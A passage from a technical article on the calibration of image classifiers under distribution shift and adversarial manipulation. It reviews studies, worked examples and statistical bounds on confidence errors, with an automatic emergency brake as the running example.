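Recalibration works when the held-out pictures come from the same source as the pictures the network will classify, which a car maker can't ensure for a whole winter. In the earlier day-and-dusk example, a score of 0.8 matched the average accuracy because half the pictures with that score were daytime ones, all classified correctly, and half were dusk ones, of which 60% were classified correctly. If dusk pictures make up nine in ten of those scored 0.8 in December, accuracy at that score falls to 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.64, even though the network is the same and no picture has become harder.

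Dong, Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Expectation Consistency Loss*, worked out exactly when a class occurs equally often at a given score in two populations of pictures. They assume covariate shift, in which the mixture of pictures changes but any given picture is just as likely to show a pedestrian as before. The frequency then stays the same if, and only if, the pictures that receive the score have the same average true probability of the class in both populations. The pictures don't have to look alike. In their example, the input is a single number x, and both the score and the true probability depend only on how far x is from zero. Moving the average input from −0.5 to 0.5 changes the population, but a score of 0.75 still goes to inputs at −1 and 1, where the class occurs half the time. The score is as overconfident after the move as before it, so a classifier can meet the condition and still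 be badly calibrated.

So a classifier can stay calibrated when the population changes. But the condition for this concerns true probabilities, so nobody can verify it for photographs without labels from the new population. Experiments are needed to find out how often it fails.

### Artificial damage

The standard experiment is from Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*. They trained a 20-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer one on ImageNet, then altered the test images in 16 ways, such as blur, noise and artificial fog, at five strengths each. This gave 80 altered, labelled test sets per dataset. They fitted temperatures on unaltered images only, as a manufacturer without bad-weather images would have to.

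The experiments also included methods that average over several networks. A deep ensemble is a group of networks trained separately on the same data from different random starting weights. Its score is the average of their softmax scores. Suppose three of five networks score an odd shape in fog as "pedestrian" at 0.95, and the other two score it at 0.05. Each network is nearly certain, but the average is 0.59. On a clear picture of a pedestrian, all five would give 0.95, and so would the ensemble. Averaging lowers confidence where the networks disagree, which is usually where the training data didn't determine the answer. It doesn't lower confidence when all five make the same mistake.

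Monte Carlo dropout imitates an ensemble using a single network. Dropout switches off a random selection of a network's units at each training step, and engineers normally turn it off after training. Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on, runs the same picture through the network many times and averages the scores. It requires only one set of stored weights but still needs a separate computation for every run.

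Ovadia and colleagues used ten networks per ensemble and 128 dropout runs. Each pair of figures in the table gives the median and upper quartile of the ECE over the altered test sets, so a quarter of those sets had an ECE at or above the second figure.

| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain softmax | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
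| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Dropout, last layer only | 0.136 | 0.292 | 0.071 | 0.123 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

Temperature scaling improved calibration on damaged images, but it helped less as the damage increased. On ImageNet it removed about a fifth of the upper-quartile calibration error, while the ensemble removed two thirds. In a separate test on advertising clicks, temperature scaling was worse than no correction.

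The two-class example shows why a single temperature can't correct confidence on both clean and blurred pictures. On clean pictures, the network had a margin of 4 and an accuracy of 90%, and a temperature of 1.8 brought its confidence down to 0.90. Suppose blur lowers the margin to 3 and the accuracy to 60%. The same temperature now gives a confidence of 0.84. Lowering that to 0.60 would take a temperature of 7.4, which would reduce confidence on clean pictures to 0.63.

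The benefit of an ensemble seems to come from averaging separate networks rather than from having more weights. Ovadia and colleagues doubled the number of filters in single networks and found no improvement in accuracy or calibration under medium or heavy damage. Five networks gave most of the benefit, although ensembles of up to 50 still improved a little. In a car, running five networks takes five times the computation of a single network on every frame.

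Monte Carlo dropout had nearly as good a median ECE as the ensemble, but its Brier score on ImageNet (the squared error of all the class scores) was slightly worse than the plain network's. The Brier score also reflects how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones, so some of dropout's better calibration came from making its predictions less informative. The ensemble improved on the plain network in both measures.

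The last-layer methods were disappointing. On damaged CIFAR-10 images, dropout in the last layer alone was no better than the plain softmax. If blur has distorted the features, uncertainty about the final weights can't restore the information lost in the earlier layers. Kristiadi and colleagues proved that a Bayesian treatment of the last layer is enough to limit confidence far from the training data, but they used a different approximation from the ones tested here.

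Success on easy images didn't predict success on harder ones. On rotated and shifted handwritten digits, the best method was stochastic variational inference, which learns a distribution over the weights during training. But Ovadia and colleagues had difficulty getting it to work on ImageNet, and on corrupted CIFAR-10 images its upper-quartile expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.187, slightly worse than temperature scaling.

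These networks are old. Both Minderer and colleagues and Hekler and colleagues found that newer designs often stayed better calibrated on similarly damaged images, so I would not apply the figures to a current network. The ordering of the methods is more likely to generalize, but it may not always hold. *Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation* (2026) tested networks that label every pixel of a street scene, on images altered by noise, blur, brightness changes, compression and fog. Combining several networks reduced some calibration errors, but the effect depended on how the outputs were combined and on the error measure. The paper concludes that an ensemble alone does not reliably correct miscalibration on changed images.

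### New scanners, places and kinds of picture

Replacing a hospital scanner or moving a camera to another country changes several things at once, often including how common each class is, whereas a blur filter changes only one. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) therefore tested real changes in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* They trained 420 classifiers on eight tasks, combining five training methods with ten recalibration methods. The new images included wildlife photographs from other places, mammograms from a different scanner, tissue slides with a different stain, and drawings where the training set had photographs. Two other tasks used new subtypes of familiar classes.

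The main finding about ensembles held up. Ensembles of only three classifiers were better calibrated on the changed images than their individual members, whatever the recalibration method. Other researchers had reported ensembles that were no better calibrated than their members. Both results can be true because averaging lowers confidence, which improves calibration when the members are overconfident but makes the ensemble underconfident when they are already well calibrated.

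The temperature can be fitted to each network before averaging or to the average afterwards. Roschewitz and colleagues found that scaling each network first gave better calibration on changed pictures, while scaling the average often gave better calibration on familiar ones. A likely reason is that averaging lowers confidence, as the changed pictures require, but a temperature fitted to the average on familiar pictures reverses this.

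For single networks, they found a surprisingly simple improvement, which was to add photographs of textures, unrelated to any of the tasks, to the pictures used for recalibration. Temperature scaling with these extra pictures was at least as good on changed data as a recent method designed for the purpose. It worked even for medical scans, which look nothing like the textures. About one texture for every ten ordinary calibration pictures was a reasonable amount.

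This qualifies the poor result for temperature scaling in 2019, which came from fitting on familiar pictures alone. But the textures don't enable the network to recognise a new scanner. A single temperature applies to every picture, so if the textures raise it, confidence falls on familiar pictures too. On several of the eight tasks, calibration on familiar pictures got worse, sometimes substantially. For ensembles, adding textures often worsened calibration on both familiar and unfamiliar pictures, and Roschewitz and colleagues advise against it.

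Raising the softmax temperature to improve calibration in sleet would also push more cones over the pedestrian threshold in ordinary conditions. Most driving takes place in those conditions, so the correction could cause more false emergency braking.

Networks that started from a foundation model (a large network pretrained on a very broad dataset) were better calibrated on both familiar and changed pictures than networks trained from scratch. After an additional test, the researchers attributed this to the pretraining and not to the size of the networks. Special training losses brought no consistent benefit once the scores were recalibrated. Without recalibration, a combination of label smoothing and a reward for even scores had the lowest ECE on changed pictures in seven of the eight tasks. The researchers recommend fine-tuning several foundation models, fitting a temperature to each, and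 averaging the results.

### Satellite pictures under cloud

Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) ran a harsher test in *Beyond Accuracy*, and the results call for caution about foundation models. They trained only a linear softmax layer on top of each of 16 encoders, which are networks that turn a picture into features. Eight encoders had learned from satellite or aerial pictures, seven from ordinary photographs, and one used random filters. They then added synthetic cloud, sensor noise and motion blur to the test pictures in four collections, at five levels of severity.

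| Test pictures | Accuracy, all 16 encoders | ECE, satellite-trained | ECE, trained on ordinary photographs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean | 0.84 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Motion blur, grade 3 | 0.66 | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| Cloud, grade 3 | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| Cloud, grade 5 | 0.15 | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| Sensor noise, grade 3 | 0.15 | 0.69 | 0.43 |

At the highest grade, cloud covers the whole picture and hides the ground, so a network should spread its scores widely across the classes. If nearly all the calibration error at this grade is overconfidence, as the study's signed figures suggest, average confidence was about 0.65 while accuracy was 0.15.

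A manufacturer who chose the encoder that was best calibrated on clean images would have chosen almost at random with respect to calibration under cloud. Lehmann and colleagues ranked the encoders by ECE on clean images and again at cloud grade 3. Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.07. For rankings by accuracy, it was 0.39. These values are imprecise with only 16 encoders, but the agreement fell as severity rose for all three kinds of damage.

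Temperature scaling, fitted on 400 clean pictures, made practically no difference. At cloud grade 3, the ECE went from 0.400 to 0.403 for the satellite-trained encoders and from 0.241 to 0.251 for the others. The scores needed little correction on the clean pictures, so the fitted temperatures could do little to correct them under cloud.

Ensembles lowered the ECE at grade 3 by an average of about 0.04 for the satellite-trained encoders and less than 0.01 for the general ones. For one encoder, Prithvi, they helped slightly at grade 3 and hurt slightly at grade 5. This is only weak evidence against the 2019 result, because each ensemble consisted of five final layers on the same frozen encoder. If the encoder gives a cloud the features of a forest, all five layers receive that error. Ovadia and colleagues trained ten complete networks, whose predictions can differ far more.

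A Gaussian-process head replaces the single final layer with a probability distribution over functions from features to scores, and averages over those functions. Under heavy cloud it helped more, roughly halving the signed error (average confidence minus accuracy) at similar accuracy. But on clean pictures it tripled the ECE, from about 0.036 to 0.108. Lehmann and colleagues had to change its mathematical form and tune it further before it gave stable results, and they call it exploratory.

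Lehmann and colleagues found two possible reasons why encoders trained on satellite pictures did worse on satellite pictures. Their features changed less when the pictures were damaged, and their confidence responded less to the changes that did occur. Pearce and colleagues had suggested that confidence often falls on unfamiliar pictures because the features weaken when the expected patterns are missing. If so, an encoder whose features change little under cloud would lose that protection against overconfidence. The evidence is only correlational. Panopticon, another satellite-trained encoder, also had stable features but was among the better-calibrated encoders under cloud, and the two groups of encoders differed in design and size as well as in training data.

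The clouds are synthetic. The encoders also stayed frozen, so full retraining might give different results, but companies with few images of their own often freeze a pretrained network too.

### Pictures from the new conditions

Many methods for recalibrating under covariate shift avoid some of these failures by using pictures from the new conditions. The older approach is importance weighting. If dusk pictures make up 10% of the calibration set but 50% of the new pictures, each one counts five times as much in the fit, and each of the others counts for less. The method becomes unreliable when the difference is large, because a kind of picture that is 100 times as common in the new conditions gets a weight of 100, and a few examples then largely determine the correction. If the calibration set contains no pictures of snow, weighting cannot correct for snow.

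Dong and colleagues base their method on their condition for when calibration carries over. During training, the method groups pictures with similar scores, estimates each class's average true probability separately for the old and new pictures in each group, and penalises the difference. It needs no labels for the new pictures. One weakness is that the estimates come from an extra output layer trained on the old labels, and that layer's probabilities may be wrong on the new pictures.

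One test used three collections of digits, two handwritten and one of house numbers. The researchers trained LeNet on two of the collections and tested it on the third.

| New collection | No correction | Temperature scaling | Dong and colleagues' method | Calibration with labels from the new collection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST digits | 27.3% | 27.7% | 8.5% | 0.3% |
| USPS digits | 22.9% | 22.7% | 8.1% | 1.5% |
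| House numbers | 61.9% | 61.3% | 21.5% | 1.0% |

The figures are ECEs, averaged over ten runs. Unlabelled images from the new source removed about two thirds of the error, and labelled ones removed much more. For house numbers, the error with unlabelled images was still 20 times the error with labelled ones.

The method also requires the covariate-shift assumption that the same picture implies the same probabilities everywhere. An upright blur is more likely to be a pedestrian beside a school, and more likely to be a post or a cone beside a motorway. If the car moves from one setting to the other and the picture doesn't show which setting the car is in, the assumption is false. Dong and colleagues exclude such changes from their scope.

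A car maker could cheaply collect unlabelled winter pictures from cars already on the road. It would have to retrain the network before relying on the network's scores in winter, and it would have no data for conditions that no car had yet recorded. It could instead fit the correction on artificially altered pictures, which requires no new data. But Roschewitz and colleagues point out that this works only to the extent that the alterations resemble the changes in the images the network later receives.

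### Deliberate manipulation

Unlike weather, an attacker can search for the small change to an image that most distorts the classifier's output. Hein and colleagues searched for such changes to noise images. Changes too small for a person to notice can also make a classifier confidently mislabel a photograph. An attack can even corrupt the confidence scores while leaving every predicted label unchanged.

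*Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (Galil and El-Yaniv, 2021) demonstrates an attack on the confidence scores of ImageNet classifiers. The attack alters images to lower the confidence of right answers and raise that of wrong ones, without changing any predicted class. Accuracy therefore stays the same, but the ranking of answers by confidence can become useless. Very small changes are enough because the altered image never has to cross the boundary between two classes. The attack worked on plain softmax scores, deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout, including when the attacker had no access to the inside of the network. An important limitation is that the attacker must know the right answer for each image.

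A company that monitors only its classifier's accuracy would not notice an attack that changes the scores but not the predicted class. Someone testing the emergency brake would also learn little from the predicted class. If an altered picture is still classified as "cone" but its pedestrian score falls from 0.12 to 0.05, the car no longer brakes.

The later *Calibration Attacks* (Obadinma, 2024) describes attacks that make a network's confidence too high, too low or erratic without changing its answers. It reports that they work on both convolutional and attention-based networks, and that the defences and recalibration methods tested had significant limitations. *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks* (2024) adds that defences meant to protect the predicted class don't sufficiently protect calibration. It also notes that an attacker may gain just by disturbing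 the calibration figures a company monitors, if this forces the company to take the system out of service.

Newer defences target the confidence scores directly. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (2026) trains a network on manipulated images with a loss meant to keep uncertainty high when those images cause errors, so that the system can reject the wrong answers. On CIFAR-10, it reports a better combination of accuracy under attack and useful uncertainty than earlier training methods. The method's inventors ran these tests themselves, and attackers have often broken defences that did well when first published.

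A mathematical bound would be more convincing than surviving known attacks. In *CalCErt*, Fillioux, Christodoulidis and colleagues (2026) try to bound how much calibration can change when an attacker can alter each picture by at most a fixed amount. For each group of answers with similar confidence, they add the calibration gap on clean pictures, a margin for sampling error, and the size of the permitted change multiplied by how steeply the confidence varies with the pixels. If the gap is 0.05, the sampling margin is 0.10 (for a group of 185 pictures) and the last term is 0.20, the group's calibration error under attack should be at most 0.35.

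The bound was tested on 11 collections of medical pictures. With vision transformers and familiar pictures, it held for 90% to 99% of the groups, depending on the network and the attack. With a residual network and pictures from a changed source, it held for only 23% to 57%. Unlike a true guarantee, the bound can fail, because it is calculated as if the steepness at the original picture applied throughout the permitted range.

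The bounds are also loose. For the two smaller transformers on familiar pictures, they differed from the measured error by 0.32 to 0.50 on average. With a bound of 0.4, answers given with a confidence of 0.95 could have an accuracy as low as 0.55. Fillioux and colleagues call their work an exploratory first step, and an engineer could not yet use it to show that a braking threshold is safe.

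## What a calibration test can and cannot establish

Most of the evidence on calibration so far consists of one number, the expected calibration error (ECE) on a labelled test set. A classifier can have an ECE of zero and still be dangerous at night. Suppose a classifier gives every answer a confidence of 0.90. Nine in ten test images show daytime scenes and the rest show night scenes, and it gets 95% of the daytime images and 45% of the night images right. Its overall accuracy is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.90, which equals its confidence, so its ECE is zero. But 55% of its night answers are wrong, compared with the 10% a reader would expect from a confidence of 0.90. A larger test set with the same mixture of scenes would also give an ECE of zero.

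As in the earlier day-and-dusk example, errors in opposite directions cancel in the average. Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, measure what this average hides, which they call the grouping loss. One way to define it uses the Brier score, here the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). Its expected value is a sum:

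Brier score = calibration loss + grouping loss + irreducible loss.

The calibration loss is the average squared gap between each score and the accuracy at that score, which is zero here. The grouping loss is the variance of the true probability of being right among images with the same score. If only day and night matter, the grouping loss is 0.9 × 0.05² + 0.1 × 0.45² = 0.0225. The irreducible loss, 0.0675, comes from the randomness within each group, and the three losses add up to 0.09. Temperature scaling can't reduce the grouping loss, because it would give the day and night images the same new score.

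Perez-Lebel and colleagues looked for grouping loss in 15 networks trained on ImageNet, using ImageNet-R, a set of 30,000 pictures of familiar objects as paintings, toys, tattoos and so on. Within each confidence bin, they used the network's features to split the pictures into two regions, choosing the split on half the pictures and measuring accuracy on the other half. After recalibration, a ConvNeXt network looked calibrated overall, but it was strongly overconfident in one region and underconfident in the other. Most of the networks had substantial grouping loss on these pictures, and the effect also appeared on artificially damaged pictures.

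A car maker who recalibrates a classifier on winter pictures and gets a low expected calibration error (ECE) may still have a classifier that is overconfident in snow and underconfident in drizzle, because the two errors can cancel out in the average. A test that compared calibration across different regions of the data found little or no difference of this kind on ordinary ImageNet pictures. This is reassuring for familiar conditions, but the test gives only a lower bound, so a poor choice of regions could miss real differences.

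### Searching for hidden regions

Engineers can compare day with night because somebody thought of that division and recorded the time of each picture. *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2026) proposes a way to find miscalibrated groups of inputs that nobody has defined in advance. The method starts from the residual of each answer, which is the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong) minus the confidence. With a confidence of 0.90, a right answer has a residual of 0.10 and a wrong one has −0.90. The average residual in the example is 0.05 by day and −0.45 at night, but zero overall.

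A small neural network then rearranges the inputs so that the residuals of neighbouring inputs cancel as little as possible. It is trained to maximise the average of the squared local means of the residuals. Training also penalises arrangements that leave inputs with too few neighbours, because the network could otherwise isolate every input and random errors would look like miscalibration. The local mean around an input estimates how over- or underconfident the classifier is there.

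In a synthetic test, 10,000 points fell into three clusters, one overconfident, one underconfident and one calibrated. The overall reliability diagram looked nearly perfect. The method received no cluster labels, yet its miscalibration estimates had a 0.95 correlation with the true values.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar then applied it to 12 language models on four sets of questions, for a total of 48 combinations. In 18 of them, the calibration error of the worst region was at least 0.06 higher than the overall error, and that region held 41% of the test examples on average. A correction based on the local estimates reduced the error in both overconfident and underconfident regions. Temperature scaling reduced the overall error but often made calibration worse where it had been good.

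A search through many possible regions will find some that look bad by chance. To check for this, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar repeated the whole procedure on six combinations with shuffled training labels. The real gaps ranged from 0.049 to 0.135, and the average gaps with shuffled labels ranged from zero to 0.063. Each real gap was larger than its shuffled counterpart, so the regions are probably real. But the 0.063 gap is above the 0.06 threshold used to count the 18 combinations, so I would treat gaps near that threshold with caution.

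The method's inventors did not test it on image classifiers. It needs access to the network's internal features and thousands of labelled examples (the smallest of the four question sets had about 12,000). It can't find failures in sleet if the test set has no examples of sleet, and its inventors warn that it may miss failures in underrepresented groups.

### Calibration within many groups

If engineers can list the groups they care about, they can require calibration in each. In 2018, Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced a strong form of this requirement, called multicalibration. At every score, the event must occur at about the stated rate within each group in a chosen collection. The groups may overlap, so one picture can count towards "night", "rain" and "child" at once. The day-and-night classifier would fail if the collection included "night". Calibration within a group is still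 an average, so results on night pictures taken under street lamps could hide errors on unlit roads.

The main difficulty is getting enough data. Estimating an accuracy of about 0.90 to within 0.05, with 95% confidence, takes about 140 independent pictures (0.9 × 0.1 × (1.96/0.05)²). Estimating it to within 0.02 takes about 860. Suppose the engineers record five yes-or-no properties of each picture, such as night or rain, and want to check all 32 combinations. With ten score bins for each combination, they have 320 accuracies to estimate. At 140 pictures each, that takes about 45,000 pictures.

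Real pictures are not evenly distributed across the groups. If one picture in 10,000 shows a child at night in the rain, a random sample would need about 1.4 million pictures to contain 140 of them, and about 14 million to put 140 in each of ten bins. Deliberately collecting such scenes would require far fewer pictures. Checking the five properties one at a time would also need less data, but it could miss an error that affects only children at night.

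Testing more groups also produces more false alarms. If a perfectly calibrated classifier undergoes 320 separate tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, about 16 tests will wrongly indicate miscalibration. A stricter threshold for each test avoids this but requires still more pictures.

### Calibrated but useless

A classifier can be perfectly calibrated without using the image. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (Kumar, Liang and Ma, 2019) gives the example of a classifier that always outputs 0.5 when half the images show cats and half show dogs. The CCL-SC network was apparently a real example of much the same behavior on house numbers.

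A second way of splitting the Brier score shows what such a classifier lacks:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

Reliability is the same quantity as the calibration loss, so a low value is good despite the name. Resolution is the average squared difference between the frequency of the event at each score and its overall frequency, or base rate. It is high if the scores separate pictures with different risks. Uncertainty is the base rate times one minus the base rate, which depends on the pictures and not on the classifier. (The formula is exact when the classifier uses a fixed set of scores. With bins of varying scores, small extra terms appear.)

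Suppose 100 of 1,000 pictures show a pedestrian. One classifier gives every picture a score of 0.10, the base rate. Two other classifiers both label the same set of 100 pictures as likely to show a pedestrian, and 82 of them do. Both give a low score to the remaining 900, of which 18 show a pedestrian.

| Classifier | Pedestrian scores | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
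| Base rate | 0.10 on all | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.0900 |
| Calibrated | 0.82 or 0.02 | 0 | 0.0576 | 0.09 | 0.0324 |
| Overconfident | 0.99 or 0.01 | 0.0030 | 0.0576 | 0.09 | 0.0354 |

A calibration test would rank the base-rate classifier above the overconfident one. But if the car brakes only when the pedestrian score exceeds 0.1, the base-rate classifier misses all 100 pedestrians and the overconfident one misses 18. The Brier score correctly ranks the overconfident classifier above the base-rate one. It also rates the calibrated classifier slightly better than the overconfident one, although at this threshold the car would brake for exactly the same pictures with either.

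### Why ECE estimates disagree

Even as a measure of calibration, the ECE depends on how the tester computes it. Binning can make the result too low, because overconfidence at 0.91 can cancel underconfidence at 0.99 if both scores fall into the same bin. Kumar and colleagues proved that, with unlimited data, the binned error never exceeds the true error. They also constructed a case in which the binned error is zero and the true error is at least 0.49 on a scale from 0 to 1.

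Sorting predictions into bins can underestimate calibration error. "Verified Uncertainty Calibration" (Kumar et al., 2019) reports that the error of a recalibrated VGG-16 on ImageNet seemed to be about 0.02 with 15 bins, but finer bins revealed that it was at least twice that. These figures are for a root-mean-square version of the error, and the paper reports the same pattern for the ordinary expected calibration error (ECE). Since a softmax score can take any value between 0 and 1, no finite number of bins is sure to reveal the whole error.

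Chance, by contrast, pushes the estimate upward. A bin's accuracy almost never equals its average confidence exactly, and the absolute value in the ECE turns every chance difference into a positive error. If a perfectly calibrated classifier has a confidence of about 0.90 and the test pictures are divided equally among ten bins, the expected ECE is about 0.05 with 200 pictures, 0.017 with 2,000 and 0.005 with 20,000. Putting all 200 pictures in a single bin would also lower it to 0.017, but more real errors could then cancel each other out.

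Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, studied both effects by simulating classifiers whose true calibration error they knew. The ECE could come out too high or too low, and the best number of bins grew with the number of pictures. The bias was worst for perfectly calibrated classifiers, which is a problem for recalibration research because it mostly compares classifiers that are already close to calibrated. For example, the tiny differences that Guo and colleagues found between temperature scaling and vector scaling on CIFAR-100 can't establish which is better. The smallest medical collection that Hekler and colleagues used has 780 pictures. Even if all were used for testing, a perfectly calibrated classifier with an accuracy of 0.90 would have an ECE of nearly 0.03 in ten equally filled bins.

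The type of bin matters too. Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues (2019) point out in *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* that the usual bins have equal widths, but most softmax scores lie close to 1, so one or two bins often determine nearly the whole result. They recommend bins that hold equal numbers of predictions, which gave more stable rankings of recalibration methods as the number of bins changed. Roelofs and colleagues also found that such bins gave less biased estimates of calibration error.

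Nixon and colleagues also found that a low ECE can hide calibration errors in individual classes. On ImageNet, a method that replaces scores with observed frequencies cut the ECE from 0.067 to 0.015. When they computed the error separately for each class and then averaged, it fell only from 0.224 to 0.181. In another test, they ranked ten networks of the same design by many calibration measures. The rankings agreed moderately on CIFAR-10, with average correlations of 0.43 to 0.62, and poorly on handwritten digits, with 0.11 to 0.35. Networks of the same design may differ very little, so some of this disagreement is probably noise, and a published ranking of similar networks may be mostly noise too.

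One better estimator, borrowed from weather forecasting, subtracts the squared gap expected by chance in each bin. Kumar and colleagues proved that the number of pictures it needs grows with the square root of the number of bins, instead of with the number of bins. Roelofs and colleagues propose dividing the pictures equally among as many bins as possible while accuracy still rises from each bin to the next. Their measure picked the same recalibration method as a reference estimate for seven out of ten networks, compared with three out of ten for the ordinary ECE. The reference estimate came from a fitted curve, so it could also be wrong.

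Engineers can also make the classifier easier to test. Kumar and colleagues fit a smooth correction to the scores, sort the corrected scores into bins, and have the classifier output only each bin's average. A classifier with ten possible pedestrian scores has only ten frequencies to check, and there are no scores in between where errors could go unnoticed. However, the classifier no longer distinguishes between pictures in the same bin.

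### What significance tests add

An engineer can't tell from an ECE of 0.02 alone whether it reflects miscalibration or a small test set. Lane describes two ways to find out. Bootstrapping resamples the test set many times with replacement and recomputes the ECE each time to see how much it varies. Consistency resampling draws new labels at random from an assumed relation between score and accuracy. If that relation is perfect calibration, the results show how large an ECE can arise by chance.

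Vennos, Xing and Franck (2026), in *Multiclass Calibration Assessment and Recalibration of Probability Predictions*, offer a test that uses the scores of all classes and needs no bins. It takes one class c as a baseline and fits, for every other class j,

log(g_j / g_c) = log δ_j + γ_j log(x_j / x_c),

where x stands for the original scores and g for the corrected ones. If every δ and γ is 1, the scores need no correction. The test compares how well the labels fit the original scores with how well they fit the best correction, and gives a p-value, the probability of an improvement at least this large if the scores were calibrated. Temperature scaling is the special case in which every δ is 1 and every γ is 1/T, so the test can detect errors in particular classes that a single temperature leaves behind.

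Vennos and colleagues recalibrated a convolutional network with 93% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and tested it on 2,000 held-out pictures. Temperature scaling and vector scaling both gave an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.020, so an engineer who looked only at the ECE would have called them equally good. But the calibration test gave a p-value of 0.002 for temperature scaling, which is evidence of miscalibration, and 0.142 for vector scaling. The fitted values showed that the problem involved cats and dogs. If the classifier in an automatic braking system had similar trouble with pedestrians and cones, this kind of test could reveal it.

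Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it. A p-value of 0.142 means that the test found no clear error in 2,000 pictures, and in Vennos and colleagues' simulations it missed small errors much more often in small samples. But as Lane notes, any real classifier will fail given enough pictures, even if its errors are too small to matter. An upper limit on the size of the error would be more useful to a safety engineer than a pass or fail result. The test also uses only scores and labels, so it would pass a classifier whose day and night errors cancel within each class.

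### How many pictures a small risk takes

Safety claims usually concern answers that are almost never wrong, and differences between their error rates barely affect the ECE. Suppose a classifier estimates a 1 in 10,000 risk of error for every picture, when the true risk is 1 in 1,000. It understates the risk tenfold, but its ECE is only 0.0009, well below the noise in most tests.

So it makes more sense to count errors directly. For the brake, pictures with a very low pedestrian score are an important group, because the car drives on when the score is low. Suppose engineers collect n independent pictures from this group and none shows a pedestrian. If a fraction p of all such pictures showed a pedestrian, the probability of this result would be (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this probability drops to 0.05. Since ln 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is about −p when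 p is small, the bound is about 3/n.

| Claimed rate | Pictures needed with no errors | With one error | With two errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 | 6,300 |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 4.7 million | 6.3 million |

Even if a network classified all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures confidently and correctly, the result could therefore not support a claim that its error rate is below about 1 in 3,300. Only pictures in the relevant score range count, so if a twentieth of the test set falls in that range, the engineers need 60,000 pictures to get 3,000 that count. The pictures must also be independent, which successive video frames are not.

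The bound applies to the mixture of pictures in the test, just as the ECE does. If 300 of the 3,000 error-free pictures were taken at night, the bound for night alone is 1 in 100. Supporting a claim of 1 in 1,000 for night driving requires 3,000 error-free night pictures.

Engineers can also invalidate the bound by choosing the threshold after seeing the results. Suppose they find the pedestrian with the lowest score in the test set and set the threshold just below that score. No test picture below the threshold then shows a pedestrian, but only because they chose the threshold that way. They have to fix the threshold first and then count errors on new pictures.

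### Wrong labels

Calibration tests treat the labels as true. Suppose a classifier is right on 99.9% of the pictures where its confidence is 0.999, but 1% of their labels are wrong at random. Its measured accuracy on them will be about 98.9%, so it will look overconfident. A temperature fitted to these labels would tend to lower confidence that was already correct.

Wrong labels can also distort an error count. Suppose the classifier makes no mistakes on 3,000 pictures with low pedestrian scores, but annotators have wrongly labeled 0.5% of them as pedestrians. The test then shows about 15 apparent misses, which raises the upper bound to about 1 in 130. This is fairly easy to fix by rechecking those 15 pictures and correcting their labels.

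The opposite mistake is more dangerous. If the classifier misses a dark figure at the roadside and the annotator misses it too, the picture counts as a success and nobody has a reason to check it again. Such mistakes are likely to coincide, since both were looking at the same poor picture. Every real miss either contradicts its label or goes with a wrong label, so the rate of misses is at most the rate of contradictions plus the rate of wrong labels, e. With no contradictions in n pictures, the bound becomes

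3/n + e.

If as many as 1 in 1,000 labels could be wrong, no number of test pictures without a recorded error can bring the upper bound on the classifier's error rate below 1 in 1,000. Supporting a claimed rate of 1 in a million requires labels with fewer than one mistake in a million, or evidence that annotators rarely miss the same pedestrians as the classifier.

The engineers also have to measure e. If they check 3,000 of the labels and find no mistakes, the 95% upper bound on e is again 1 in 1,000. Together with the 3,000 error-free pictures, this supports a miss rate of at most 1 in 500, but with only 90% confidence, because either bound could fail. The pictures they check must come from the same low-score group. The checkers also need better information than the annotator had, such as a later frame or an image from a heat-sensitive camera, because a second look at the same dark picture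 would probably repeat the mistake.

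## Experiments on withholding doubtful outputs

Engineers can lower a classifier's error rate by withholding the answers most likely to be wrong. In selective classification, the system scores each answer and withholds those that score below a threshold. Softmax confidence is the simplest such score, and it doesn't have to be calibrated for this purpose because only the order of the scores matters. If every wrong answer scored 0.97 and every right one 0.99, a threshold of 0.98 would remove all the errors, even if the classifier were grossly overconfident.

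Coverage is the share of answers that the system accepts, and selective risk is the error rate among the accepted answers. Suppose a classifier labels ten pictures with confidences of 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60 and 0.50, and the answers at 0.95, 0.70 and 0.50 are wrong.

| Threshold | Coverage | Errors accepted | Selective risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.97 | 30% | 0 | 0% |
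| 0.95 | 40% | 1 | 25% |
| 0.80 | 70% | 1 | 14% |
| 0.70 | 80% | 2 | 25% |
| 0.50 | 100% | 3 | 30% |

A risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage. A stricter confidence threshold doesn't always lower the risk. In one example, a classifier gives seven answers at a threshold of 0.80, and one is wrong. Raising the threshold to 0.95 discards three correct answers but keeps the mistake, so the risk rises from 14% to 25%.

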